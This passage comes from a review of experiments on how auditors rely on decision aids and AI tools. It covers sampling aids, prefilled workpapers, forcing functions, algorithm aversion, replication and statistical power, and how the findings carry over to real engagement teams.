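Tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor can accept in the account. The auditor finds the assurance factor, which runs from 1 to 3 in the 1999 version, by describing in words the client's risk and how far other audit work covers the same account. Suppose an account is worth $3 million, the tolerable misstatement is $100,000, and the risk is "slightly below maximum". If the auditor calls the reliance on other work "moderate", the factor is 2.0 and the sample is 60 items, compared with 1.6 and 48 items if the auditor calls it "substantial".

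Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) tested an earlier version of this aid. According to *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001), some auditors in the experiment used the full aid, while others supplied only the inputs, without knowing how the formula would combine them. The second group's inputs implied significantly larger samples. Kachelmeier and Messier inferred that auditors who could see the formula had worked backward, choosing inputs that produced a sample size they already considered reasonable. *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) found the same behavior among 149 experienced auditors using the revised aid. An extra worksheet for setting tolerable misstatement raised sample sizes slightly but did not stop the working backward.

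Both studies inferred from differences between groups that auditors worked backward. Farewell recorded it directly, with software that logged every input. Auditors entered their inputs, saw the resulting sample size, and could then change the inputs if it wasn't the size they wanted. In her main comparison, 21 of 70 auditors changed something. The share was 33% among auditors using their own firm's aid and 25% among those using the unfamiliar AICPA aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with a tool therefore didn't seem to stop auditors from changing its inputs to get the sample size they wanted.

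The changes did not significantly alter the average sample size. However, auditors who assume that more of the client's controls have been tested should need smaller samples, and Farewell found that working backward removed this relationship. Some of the changes may still have been reasonable. An auditor who has misjudged what the AICPA means by "moderate" is right to correct the input, and the software's question about the desired size may have prompted some auditors to reconsider. Because the case had no correct sample size, we can't tell which auditors were correcting a mistake and which were avoiding work.

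Auditors can also adjust their inputs to get the result they want in any modern tool that takes judgments as inputs, including one that lets them choose which product characteristics go into a forecast. A firm could keep a log like Farewell's and show reviewers each input that changed after the result appeared. This would take auditors almost no time. But someone who knows the formula can work out which inputs will produce the result they want before entering any, and the log would then show only one set of inputs.

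### Giving an answer or working through questions

Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared three aids for assessing the risk that a client's managers have committed fraud, a task few auditors have experience with. Some auditors had a checklist, some had a statistical model that gave only a suggested assessment, some had an expert system designed to involve them more in the decision, and the rest had no aid.

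Auditors with the expert system were best at distinguishing between cases with different levels of fraud risk. They chose more consistent audit responses than auditors with the statistical model, who distinguished between cases better than auditors with a checklist or no aid.

This experiment bears more directly on calibration than most of the older ones, because Eining and colleagues measured whether auditors could tell cases apart, not just how closely they followed the aid. However, the expert system and the statistical model differed in more than whether they engaged the user, so the experiment can't show that engagement alone made the difference. It also didn't test whether auditors noticed when the expert system was wrong.

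According to Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors that Influence an Auditor's Decision*, a 1989 experiment by Pincus found that a questionnaire about warning signs made auditors collect information more completely and uniformly. But complete information doesn't guarantee that auditors will weigh it well. In an experiment by Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, senior auditors with a decision aid lowered their fraud assessments more in response to irrelevant information than those without one. One possible explanation is that giving every item its own line makes trivial items seem to deserve equal attention.

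Decisions can also improve without more reliance on an aid. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups using an aid with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions even though they relied on it less. If the study had measured only reliance, the lower reliance would have looked like a failure. Perhaps group members used the list to start a discussion and then corrected one another.

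A tool that supplies the answer can also limit how much people learn about the task. Hayes describes an experiment by Glover and colleagues in which students worked out a taxpayer's liability. Those with a computerized aid learned less about the task than those without one, and they relied on the aid too much given its limited accuracy.

Working through questions takes longer than reading a score, and the auditor spends that extra time on every client. Auditors can also repeat their answers from the last client without thinking. Or they can still work backward, by learning which answers lead to a low-risk rating and giving those.

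### Who relies, and when reliance does harm

Arnold and Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why the same tool can help one user and harm another. "Dominance" means that the tool, rather than the person, ends up controlling the decision. Sutton, Arnold and Holt revised the theory in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (2022).

According to the theory, people with little experience of a task rely on a tool most, and their reliance falls as they gain experience. More experienced people rely on a tool when the task is complex, when they know the tool well, and when its reasoning seems similar to an expert's, which Sutton and colleagues call cognitive congruence.

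Whether reliance helps then depends on how the user's expertise compares with the expertise built into the tool. If the two match, the theory predicts better decisions, because the user can question the tool as they would a colleague. If a novice uses an expert-level tool, the theory predicts a greater risk of poor decisions, because the novice may enter poor inputs and can't tell when the output is unreasonable. In Arnold and colleagues' 2004 study of insolvency professionals, an intelligent system increased bias in novices' decisions but reduced it in experts' decisions.

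The 2022 version adds an explanation of how the harm occurs. Novices focus on completing the software's steps instead of thinking about the decision. They then miss problems the software doesn't flag (omission errors) and follow recommendations they should have checked (commission errors). Because the work goes smoothly, they also overestimate what they know. Sutton and colleagues expect restrictive designs, which lead the user through a fixed sequence, to make these problems worse.

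Seow (2011) ran an experiment on evaluating a company's internal controls. One system made users mark each control on a list as present or absent. The other showed a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the first system were much more likely to miss weaknesses that it hadn't prompted them to consider. A team working through a list of flagged journals could similarly clear every flag without considering what the tool left out.

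The theory also predicts that skills decline with long use. When Dowling and colleagues (2008) had audit seniors identify risks without software, those from firms with highly restrictive systems did significantly worse than those from firms with less restrictive ones. The researchers couldn't assign seniors to firms at random, so differences in recruitment or training could also explain the gap. Experts may lose skills too if the software lets them leave the decision to it whenever they trust it. Sutton and colleagues describe a corporate finance department that automated a tax-planning task, dropped the system a few years later, and found that its staff could no longer do the work.

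The theory fits some of the evidence on auditors badly. It does not obviously explain why seniors in the Heartland experiment discounted a sound estimate from an AI system more than the same estimate from a person. Sutton and colleagues regard that comparison as outside their theory, because firms usually give auditors one system rather than a choice of advisers. Studies have also rarely tested all four conditions for reliance together, and two that tried could not assess familiarity because every participant knew the tool well. The theory is most useful to a firm as a warning against giving its most restrictive tools to its least experienced staff, who tend to prefer them, according to research that Sutton and colleagues cite.

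### What the software fills in

Many firms give auditors workpapers prefilled with last year's risk ratings and the evidence for them. Those ratings carry over unless the auditor changes them. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested how this default affects auditors' judgment and whether a message from the firm could help.

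The participants were 111 audit staff from several firms, with an average of 14 months' experience. Each read about a client and rated 19 risks from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Since the previous year, eight risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Some auditors received prefilled workpapers, while others received blank ones and could look up last year's in a separate file.

Half the auditors also read a message saying that the firm's leaders wanted them to get the direction of each change right and not to worry about the exact number. It explained that raising a rating when risk had increased would help the team catch misstatements, and that lowering one when risk had decreased would save hours. The table shows the average number of risks that auditors rated correctly. For risks that had changed, Bonner and Majors counted any move in the right direction as correct.

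| Workpaper | Message | Changed risks (out of 14) | Unchanged risks (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Prefilled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the message, auditors with prefilled workpapers caught only about half of the changes. They did better than the others on risks that had stayed the same, where last year's rating was still correct. The better format therefore depends on how many of the client's risks have changed. In the experiment, where most risks had changed, auditors got about 12 of the 19 ratings right with prefilled workpapers and 13 with blank ones. If they had performed at the same rates for a client with only five changed risks, they would have gotten about 15 right with prefilled workpapers and 12 with blank ones. But a missed increase in risk can leave a misstatement undetected, whereas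 an unnecessary increase mostly wastes hours, so a firm might still prefer blank workpapers for a stable client.

The message helped auditors with prefilled workpapers catch nearly two more changes (one-tailed p = 0.006) without making them more likely to change ratings that should have stayed the same. This is an improvement in calibration, because a message that only made auditors more willing to change ratings would have reduced their accuracy on the unchanged risks.

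Bonner and Majors slightly overstate their result when they say that the message fully removed the harm from prefilling. Auditors with prefilled workpapers still caught 0.85 fewer changes than those with blank ones. This gap was not significant, but with fewer than 30 auditors in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The interaction that tests whether the message reduced the effect of prefilling was also marginal (one-tailed p = 0.063).

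The wording probably matters. In an earlier experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter, reminders to be skeptical and not to rely merely on previous audits had no effect. The newer message was meant to address three reasons auditors leave a default alone: they may think the firm approves of it, they may expect to regret a wrong change more than a wrong failure to change, and changing it takes more thought. Telling them to focus on direction also meant they didn't have to worry about whether a risk deserved a 4 or a 5. The experiment scored only the direction, so firms that use the exact rating to plan their tests would have to check that it didn't become less accurate.

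These defaults came from last year's audit rather than from a model. A machine-learning tool that fills in this year's risk scores could produce the same inertia, and auditors might be even slower to change a score that looks up to date. The message takes a minute to read, while blank workpapers take extra time on every line. Even with blank workpapers, auditors can avoid fresh thought by copying and pasting last year's answers.

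### Having to record a reason

Firms can require auditors to give a written reason for departing from a tool's output, for accepting it, or for both. Farewell describes a rule at Grant Thornton, a large accounting firm, under which auditors had to write a memo if their sample differed from the decision aid's by ten items or more. The rule made it more work to disagree openly than to adjust the tool's inputs. In the earlier example, an auditor who wanted 48 items instead of 60 could write the memo or avoid it by changing "moderate" to "substantial".

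Requiring auditors to give reasons only when they override the tool encourages them to accept its outputs. This may suit a firm whose auditors rely too little on a very accurate tool. But it would also discourage them from rejecting faulty outputs, and reviewers who saw few overrides might conclude that the tool was working well.

Some evidence suggests that having to give reasons improves judgment. Hayes reports that in a 1992 experiment by Ashton, auditors predicted bond ratings more accurately and consistently when they had to justify their decisions, and also when they had a statistical aid. Bond ratings have known answers, so this was a gain in accuracy rather than just a change in reliance. This result doesn't show whether the justifications helped auditors spot the aid's errors.

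The time required grows quickly with the number of outputs. Two minutes of writing for each of the 218 flags in the earlier journal-entry example would take more than seven hours, and auditors would soon start pasting in a standard sentence. The prefilled workpapers already had last year's text in the space for evidence, so an auditor could satisfy the documentation requirement by leaving it there.

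A firm could limit the extra work by asking for reasons on a random selection of both acceptances and overrides. Auditors wouldn't know in advance which decisions they would have to explain, and neither accepting nor overriding would be easier to document. The form could ask for a fact specific to the item, such as an invoice number or an appraisal date, so that auditors couldn't just reuse a standard sentence. Such a fact would at least show that the auditor had opened the document.

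### Judging before seeing the output

The tool can also hide its output until the auditor has recorded a judgment. An auditor of the bank's loan-loss allowance might write down a range of $45 million to $55 million, and the main reasons for it, before the software reveals its estimate of $52 million. If the software produced $80 million, the auditor would see at once that the difference needed explaining, whereas someone who saw $80 million first might find reasons why it could be right.

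People who record their own judgment first may still abandon it when it is correct. Sutton and colleagues describe a study by Goddard and colleagues (2014) in which physicians used a system that suggested diagnoses. Physicians tended to abandon their own diagnosis if it was not among the suggestions, and in 5.2% of all cases the diagnosis they abandoned was correct. More experienced physicians did this less. The 5.2% includes only correct diagnoses that were abandoned, so it doesn't show whether the system did more harm than good.

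People can also hold too firmly to a first judgment, as many did in the advice experiments described earlier. Auditors who worked backward with the sampling aid adjusted its inputs to reach a sample size they already had in mind. Judging first should therefore protect against over-reliance better than against under-reliance, so it is a questionable remedy for auditors who already discount AI estimates.

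Firms can also choose whether auditors see data visualizations before or after the underlying numbers. In the experiment on inherited charts, auditors without charts did better than those who inherited them, which gives firms a reason to show the numbers first. But the experiment compared having charts with not having them, so it didn't test the order. To do that, researchers would have to give every auditor both, show the charts first to some and last to others, and include some charts that left out the warning sign.

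A full independent estimate can take days, which defeats much of the purpose of the software. A rough range is quicker and may expose a large error, though not a small one. When the tool flags hundreds of journals, judging each entry first would mean doing the tool's work by hand, so a firm could do this only for a sample.

Auditors can comply without thinking by entering the client's figure or last year's figure as their own estimate, or by giving a range so wide that no output could contradict it. They can also ask a colleague who has already seen the tool's result. The software could lock the first estimate and show it to the reviewer, but auditors might then worry about looking foolish and choose a figure close to the client's because it is easy to defend.

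### Steps that make people stop and think

Judging first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users engage with a decision before they can proceed. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to decisions made with AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that the 2021 study found forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

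Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on the plans that AI systems present before carrying out long tasks, a newer kind of output. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted error, which was a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The other two were sound, so the researchers could measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

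Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Others had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted them significantly more often than that group (p = 0.008), the highest rate of any group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively, but neither question produced a significant difference from the control group, so the experiment does not show that asking either question is better than asking neither. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

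In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate verdicts than no question at all, the reverse of the simple averages. The same analysis reversed which tasks were easier, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backward. Until someone resolves this, a firm shouldn't treat the assumptions question as proven to improve accuracy.

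More encouragingly, overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two exercises combined. But they rated the combination the most helpful, even though it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. A firm that chooses a design by asking auditors which one they like could easily pick one that doesn't improve their judgment.

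An audit tool that proposes a plan for testing revenue could use the same kind of question. The plan might assume that the client's shipping dates are reliable, and an auditor who noticed this could compare some of them with the carriers' records. A plan for testing a loan-loss estimate might assume that property appraisals are recent. The auditor can check both assumptions, whereas imagining what would happen if a step failed may not produce anything to check.

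Auditors could easily answer the question without thinking about it. Participants in the experiment had to examine only one step of each plan and could choose an assumption from a short list. Many looked at more steps than required, but they were being observed and could earn a bonus for good feedback. An auditor near a filing deadline could click the first option under the simplest step. A firm could ask the question only for outputs where a mistake would be material, so that auditors saw it a few times per audit instead of hundreds.

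## Which effects replicate

For most interventions, the evidence from auditors comes from one experiment, and its result can be due to chance or to some peculiarity of the case. Researchers can check for chance with a direct replication, which uses the original materials with a new sample. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different task to see whether it holds beyond the original case. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret than a failed direct one, because the original result may be wrong or the new task may not suit the idea.

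### Repeated tests in auditing

Audit researchers seldom publish replications, and there appears to be no direct replication of any intervention that targets auditors' reliance on a tool. The closest is *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019), which repeated a 2016 study of how supervisors judge skepticism. It again found that they reward appropriate skepticism when it uncovers a misstatement and penalize it when it finds nothing. This penalty is an obstacle to following up on warnings, and the remedy the paper tested did not work.

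The main conceptual replication is of algorithm aversion. Commerford and colleagues found it with a bank's loans, and Commerford and Holman found it again with an insurer's claims when the memo was brief, but not when it was detailed. Averaged over both memos, auditors proposed adjustments of about $17.4 million on human evidence and $14.9 million on AI evidence. The two studies share a lead researcher and a similar design, so they are not fully independent. The Dutch experiments on self-affirmation, by a different team, add some separate support, because auditors who had written about their weakest skills also discounted AI-based advice.

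People in related roles don't always share this aversion. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment on how financial managers respond when their auditor challenges the value of a patent. At companies that used AI, managers accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system rather than a person. Managers at other companies trusted the AI almost as much as a person. Auditors in the Heartland experiment may therefore have been wrong to expect that managers would be harder to convince with AI evidence. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), a forecasting experiment with 87 people, also did not find aversion immediately after an algorithm gave bad advice.

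Two older findings have been repeated more often. Three experiments found signs that auditors work backward with sampling aids, and three found that auditors rely more on a decision aid when a lawsuit or audit failure would cost them more. Neither finding shows an improvement in judgment.

Dissertations often report null results that journals might not publish. Watson found no significant effect of explaining an AI tool. Holmstrom, in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership* (2021), found no overall effect of making the method visible or giving auditors a choice of input. Yet Li's review cites a 2020 paper by Holmstrom to suggest that transparency and ownership may increase reliance. Someone who read only the review could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence.

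### The evidence for each intervention

The table counts experiments in which auditors worked with a tool, a decision aid or AI-supported advice. An experiment that tested two interventions counts in both rows. The table may not include every relevant experiment.

| Intervention | Auditor experiments | Main effect | Where it reverses or fails | Faulty outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 3 | Slightly more reliance on AI in one, no clear effect in two | May lower reliance on human specialists | No |
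| Accuracy record | 1 | More reliance | No gain for an algorithm when members of the public filled in a loan application | No |
| Description of the tool | 2 | More reliance on a "learning" model; more biased judgment with a "sophisticated" tool | No effect of "learning" when uncertainty is low, or of "sophisticated" when a supervisor wants more skepticism | No |
| Control and ownership | 3 | More follow-up of a warning; no overall effect on use of an estimate | May lower reliance among auditors unfamiliar with the subject | No |
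| Litigation and inspection | At least 5 | More reliance on established aids | Inspection risk lowers reliance on analytics after a fixed-mindset prompt | Yes, an aid that was right half the time |
| Rewards for follow-up | 1 | More skepticism toward flags | No gain when most flags are false | Only in the tool's past record |
| Prompts | 4 | More reliance | The best wording depends on the auditor's motives | No |
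| Tool and workflow design | At least 9 | Mixed, with better judgment in a few | Auditors work backward or leave defaults alone | Yes, outdated default ratings |

The number of experiments on an intervention is a poor guide to how well it works. Design has been tested in the most experiments, but they covered many different features, some of them decades old. Four experiments on prompts measured how much auditors relied on advice or analytics, but none could show whether auditors would also accept bad advice. The single experiment on prefilled workpapers measured both overreliance and underreliance.

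### What makes a single result fragile

Researchers often exclude participants who seem inattentive, but they define inattention differently. Those who ran the 2019 Heartland experiment dropped auditors who misremembered details of the case, and the main interaction was significant only after these exclusions. Commerford and Holman dropped 13 managers who finished in under 11 minutes and one who took about 10,000 minutes, but kept the 18% who could not correctly say whether the firm's evidence came from people or from a system. Ulla and Commerford dropped 22 of their 122 auditors for spending more than 15 minutes on a single screen, and 35 business graduates for finishing in less than nine minutes.

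Each rule is reasonable, and Commerford and Holman set their time limit before they analyzed the data. But a researcher who chose among these rules after seeing the results could pick the one that favored the prediction. Time limits can also exclude more participants from one group than another, because those given a longer memo are less likely to finish too quickly. Reporting the result for all participants as well as for the attentive ones would show how much it depends on the exclusions.

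One-tailed tests are another weakness. When a result goes in the predicted direction, a one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed one. Ulla and Commerford report a one-tailed p-value of 0.04 for an interaction in both of their experiments. The two-tailed values would be about 0.09 and 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A one-tailed test makes sense if a result in the other direction would mean the same as no result. That is hard to argue here, because an opposite result would have been interesting in either study. Ulla and Commerford acknowledge that accountants might prefer static algorithms because they are easier to document, and Commerford and Holman acknowledge that more detail could raise or lower reliance.

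Planned contrasts are easy to misread. A contrast multiplies each group's average by its preset weight and adds up the results. Commerford and Holman's gave weight only to the brief-memo groups, so it tested the $6.44 million gap between human and AI evidence there. To test whether the detailed memo changed that gap, the weights would be +1 and −1 for the brief memo, and −1 and +1 for the detailed one:

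(19.20 − 12.76) − (15.74 − 16.66) = $7.36 million

This number is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. Its two-tailed p-value would be about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the planned contrast. A reader who sees only that "the planned contrast was significant" might think that result settled both questions.

The least reliable results are often moderators that researchers find after the main effect has failed. A moderator is a factor, such as experience, that changes the size of an effect. Suppose an intervention does nothing and a researcher checks five unrelated traits, each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one appears to matter is:

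1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Holmstrom's finding about familiarity with warranties emerged this way. It may still be real, but a researcher needs to predict it in advance and test it in a new sample. Commerford and Holman checked five measures of experience and reported that none changed their result, which is more informative than mentioning only a measure that did.

### How often an experiment would detect a real effect

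Statistical power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant result when the effect is real. It depends on the number of people in each group and on the size of the effect, usually expressed as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect. For a two-tailed test at the 5% level:

power ≈ Φ(*d* × √(*n* / 2) − 1.96)

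Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below the number in parentheses. With 25 people per group and a medium effect, that number is 0.5 × √12.5 − 1.96 = −0.19, so the power is 42%. With 43 people per group, the power is 64%. An exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from a small sample, gives 41% and 63%.

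Many findings about auditors are interactions, in which an effect appears in one condition but not in another. An interaction compares two differences, each with its own random error, so *n* / 2 in the formula becomes *n* / 4.

| People per group | Power to detect a medium difference between two groups | Power to detect that the difference exists in one condition but not the other |
|---|---|---|
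| 25 | 42% | 24% |
| 30 | 49% | 28% |
| 43 | 64% | 37% |
| 126 | 98% | 80% |

The first row is about the size of the auditor experiments by Commerford and Holman and by Ulla and Commerford. The second is the size Holmstrom and Peters plan for the ranking exercise in their registered report, and the third is the average group size in the 2019 Heartland experiment. Registering a design makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward, but it doesn't increase power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would take about 504 auditors for an interaction among four groups.

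A failed replication is weak evidence that an effect is absent if the replication had low power. If two teams each ran an experiment with 25 people per group on a real, medium effect, the chance that both found it would be only 18%.

Small samples also make significant results overstate the true effect. With 25 people per group, a difference must exceed about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, an experiment that estimates it accurately will miss that threshold, and only experiments that overestimate it will be significant. A firm that reads only significant results should therefore expect a smaller benefit in its own trial than those results report.

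### Larger studies outside auditing

Researchers in other fields can recruit hundreds of people online, so they have tested some of the same ideas with more statistical power. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered conceptual replication of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiment on adjustable algorithms. Its 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals.

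Of the participants who had to either use a model's predictions unchanged or work without them, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles (p = 0.003). Charts showing how the model worked made little difference to this choice, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without them. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect of the charts on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

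Being able to adjust the model also reduced participants' average error from 128 bicycles to 110, and a third group, who could change the predictions freely, had an average error of 100. Participants did better mainly because they used a good model more often. The model's own average error was about 80, so on average they would have done even better by leaving its predictions alone. The experiment replicates the increase in reliance, but it doesn't show that people knew when to depart from the model.

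The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. It reports the differences in Hedges' *g*, which is close to *d* but corrects for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

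Two tasks from one of the studies they discuss show why both comparisons matter.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, to 69%. They would have reached the same accuracy by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and their own judgment in the rest, so the improvement doesn't require any skill in choosing when to rely on the AI. In the bird task, random mixing could never produce more than 81%, so people who reached 90% must have followed the AI more often when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an algorithm. Across all the experiments, human-AI combinations did better than either people or AI alone when people were stronger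 (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference to these results. However, these are averages over very different settings. Almost all the variation between results (97.7%) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so an explanation could still help in a particular task.

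Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that feedback on the correct answers may matter. Participants received it in only 10 of the papers. When they had explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero.

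No experiment in the set randomly varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The experiment on predicting incomes and course results is also evidence against a role for feedback, since written explanations didn't help despite constant feedback. If feedback does matter, explanations will help auditors of complex estimates least, because those auditors seldom learn the right answer.

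Other meta-analyses have measured how much people dislike AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion among consumers (*d* = −0.21). The aversion was smaller in more realistic experiments and had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of another meta-analysis, reports a strong "human superiority effect" when people must decide whether to follow advice rather than only evaluate it. Because auditors have to make such decisions, this finding is a reason not to dismiss aversion yet.

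Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results on interventions against algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, and changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best (*g* = 0.55). One of the approaches they consider most promising is to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. In an audit firm, that would probably increase reliance on a popular tool whether or not it suited the client.

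If an intervention's true effect on auditors were also 0.23, an experiment with 25 auditors per group would detect it about 13% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 300 auditors per group, which is more than the total sample of any auditor experiment in this field.

### Which audit findings fit the wider evidence

Auditor experiments found weak results for explanations, and larger studies also found little reliable benefit. The auditor experiments therefore seem unlikely to have missed a large effect just because they were small.

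Auditors show algorithm aversion, as consumers do, but the measured effect is larger. Commerford and Holman's gap with the brief memo is about 0.6 standard deviations, almost three times the consumer average. Auditors may be more averse because they have to defend their figures to a client, or the small experiment may have overestimated the gap. The aversion may also have faded since the Heartland experiment, when very few of the auditors had used AI on an audit. Repeating the experiment with the same materials and a new sample would show whether today's seniors still discount the system.

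Giving people control over a tool has the strongest support outside auditing, but the result doesn't transfer easily to auditors. Bohlen and colleagues compared people who could adjust a tool's output with people who could only accept or reject it. Auditors who propose an audit adjustment can already move as far toward the tool's figure as they like, and those in the Heartland experiment still discounted the AI.

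Several of the more practical findings among auditors each rest on a single study. These include the findings that mindset affects how auditors respond to inspection risk, that rewards fail when most flags are false, and that a memo helped auditors follow up on inherited charts. Two experiments support the self-affirmation exercise, but both come from the same team.

The message that encouraged auditors to change outdated risk ratings is also supported by only one small study. Repeating that study would be especially useful because the message seemed to improve calibration, not just reliance. A replication could use the same workpapers with about 500 audit staff.

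## How far the results carry to real engagement teams

Repeating an experiment with several hundred auditors would show whether its result was a fluke, but not whether it holds on a real audit. Participants typically read about a fictional client, receive an output from a tool they have never used, and decide alone in well under an hour. Any manager, budget or deadline is also fictional, and participants face no consequences for a wrong decision.

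### Time, money and a client the auditor knows

In an experiment, participants act on a warning by ticking a box or writing down a larger number. On an audit, acting on one can mean days of extra testing and an awkward meeting. Auditors on real engagements therefore probably dismiss more flags, and back down from more unwelcome estimates, than participants do. They probably also accept more clean results unchecked, because a clean result lets them move on to the next account. If so, the experiments understate both under-reliance on outputs that create work and over-reliance on outputs that save it.

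Some researchers tried to recreate this pressure. For instance, the auditors who inherited charts read that they were about to exceed their budget, but nobody had to stay late because of it. Interventions that made auditors more willing to follow up, such as the memo about a colleague's effort, may therefore have weaker effects in the busy season. An explanation that an auditor can check in seconds should lose less of its effect, because it saves time.

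Auditors also know their real clients. Someone in their third year on a bank's audit may see at once that a tool's figure doesn't fit the loans, which participants in a fictional case can't do. But three years of working with the same managers can make their explanations sound more convincing, so it is hard to say whether this knowledge raises or lowers reliance on the tool. The effect of real consequences is also hard to predict, since the prospect of inspection raised reliance on analytics for some auditors and lowered it for others.

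### Several people, one output

The seniors in the Heartland experiment chose an adjustment, but in a firm they would only recommend one. Review by a manager changes how much an intervention helps. Suppose a senior accepts 40% of a tool's wrong outputs, and a manager who judges them independently accepts 40% of those the senior lets through. Then 16% of the wrong outputs get past both. If an intervention lowers the senior's rate to 30%, 12% do. An improvement of 10 percentage points in an experiment on seniors would therefore be an improvement of 4 points for the firm.

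This assumes the manager forms an independent view. A manager who sees only the senior's summary, or the same persuasive screen the senior saw, will tend to repeat the senior's mistakes, and close to 40% of the wrong outputs could go undetected.

In practice, a specialist may run the AI system and explain its output to the team. That would probably reduce the discount auditors apply to AI, because they could question the specialist and bring them to the client meeting. But auditors could miss a fault if they hear a confident conclusion and never see the inputs. Some teams may not have this help. *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025), which is based on 14 interviews, mostly with partners and staff of audit firms, quotes a technology adviser who thought the Big Four had strong technical skills but used them for consulting instead of building them into audits.

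### Tools that teams can decline

The firms in the interview study generally left the use of AI tools optional. Managers who didn't use a mature tool had to explain why, and the firm treated their reasons as feedback. A Big Four partner said that it often takes several years after a tool's launch before the firm can require it. Some tools never reach that point because the work they automate varies too much between clients.

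Experiments show the output to every participant. When a tool is optional, auditors who distrust it may never run it, so some under-reliance happens before there is any output to discount. These auditors won't see a prompt on the results screen. Those who choose the tool probably think well of it already, so they may need help spotting its errors more than encouragement to trust it.

The tools in the interviews also did narrower work than Amadeus did in the Heartland case. They mapped data, made calculations, or took a first pass through documents that an auditor then reviewed. One firm's platform had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries. Experiments on complex estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how most teams now use AI, and experiments on flags and checkable outputs may be a better one.

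The people Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed knew about automation bias and believed that training and careful deployment could control it, but many of them choose or run the tools. The researchers did not test whether auditors caught any errors, and they concede that the picture may look optimistic.

Firms normally approve a widely shared tool before teams can use it, whereas in most experiments approval is a sentence in the case materials. In its 2025 review of the six largest UK firms, the FRC found that all of them tested whether a tool produced reliable outputs from the data it received, but left engagement teams to check that the data were complete and accurate. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates. The others said they covered limitations in training and guidance, though firms typically gave formal training only on tools they expected many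 teams to use. An auditor could easily take certification to mean that the output is right for a particular client. Approval from an auditor's own employer probably increases reliance more than a sentence in a case does, including reliance on faulty outputs.

Auditors may also use unapproved tools. In Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, a software developer writes that three accounting executives asked in one month about associates using ChatGPT on engagements. This is an anecdote from someone who sells a rival product, but such use would bypass both certification and any safeguards built into the firm's own software.

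### Whether auditors are still averse to AI

Only 4% of the seniors in the Heartland experiment, about seven of 170, had used AI on an audit. The results were the same without them, but seven people are too few to show how such experience affects reliance.

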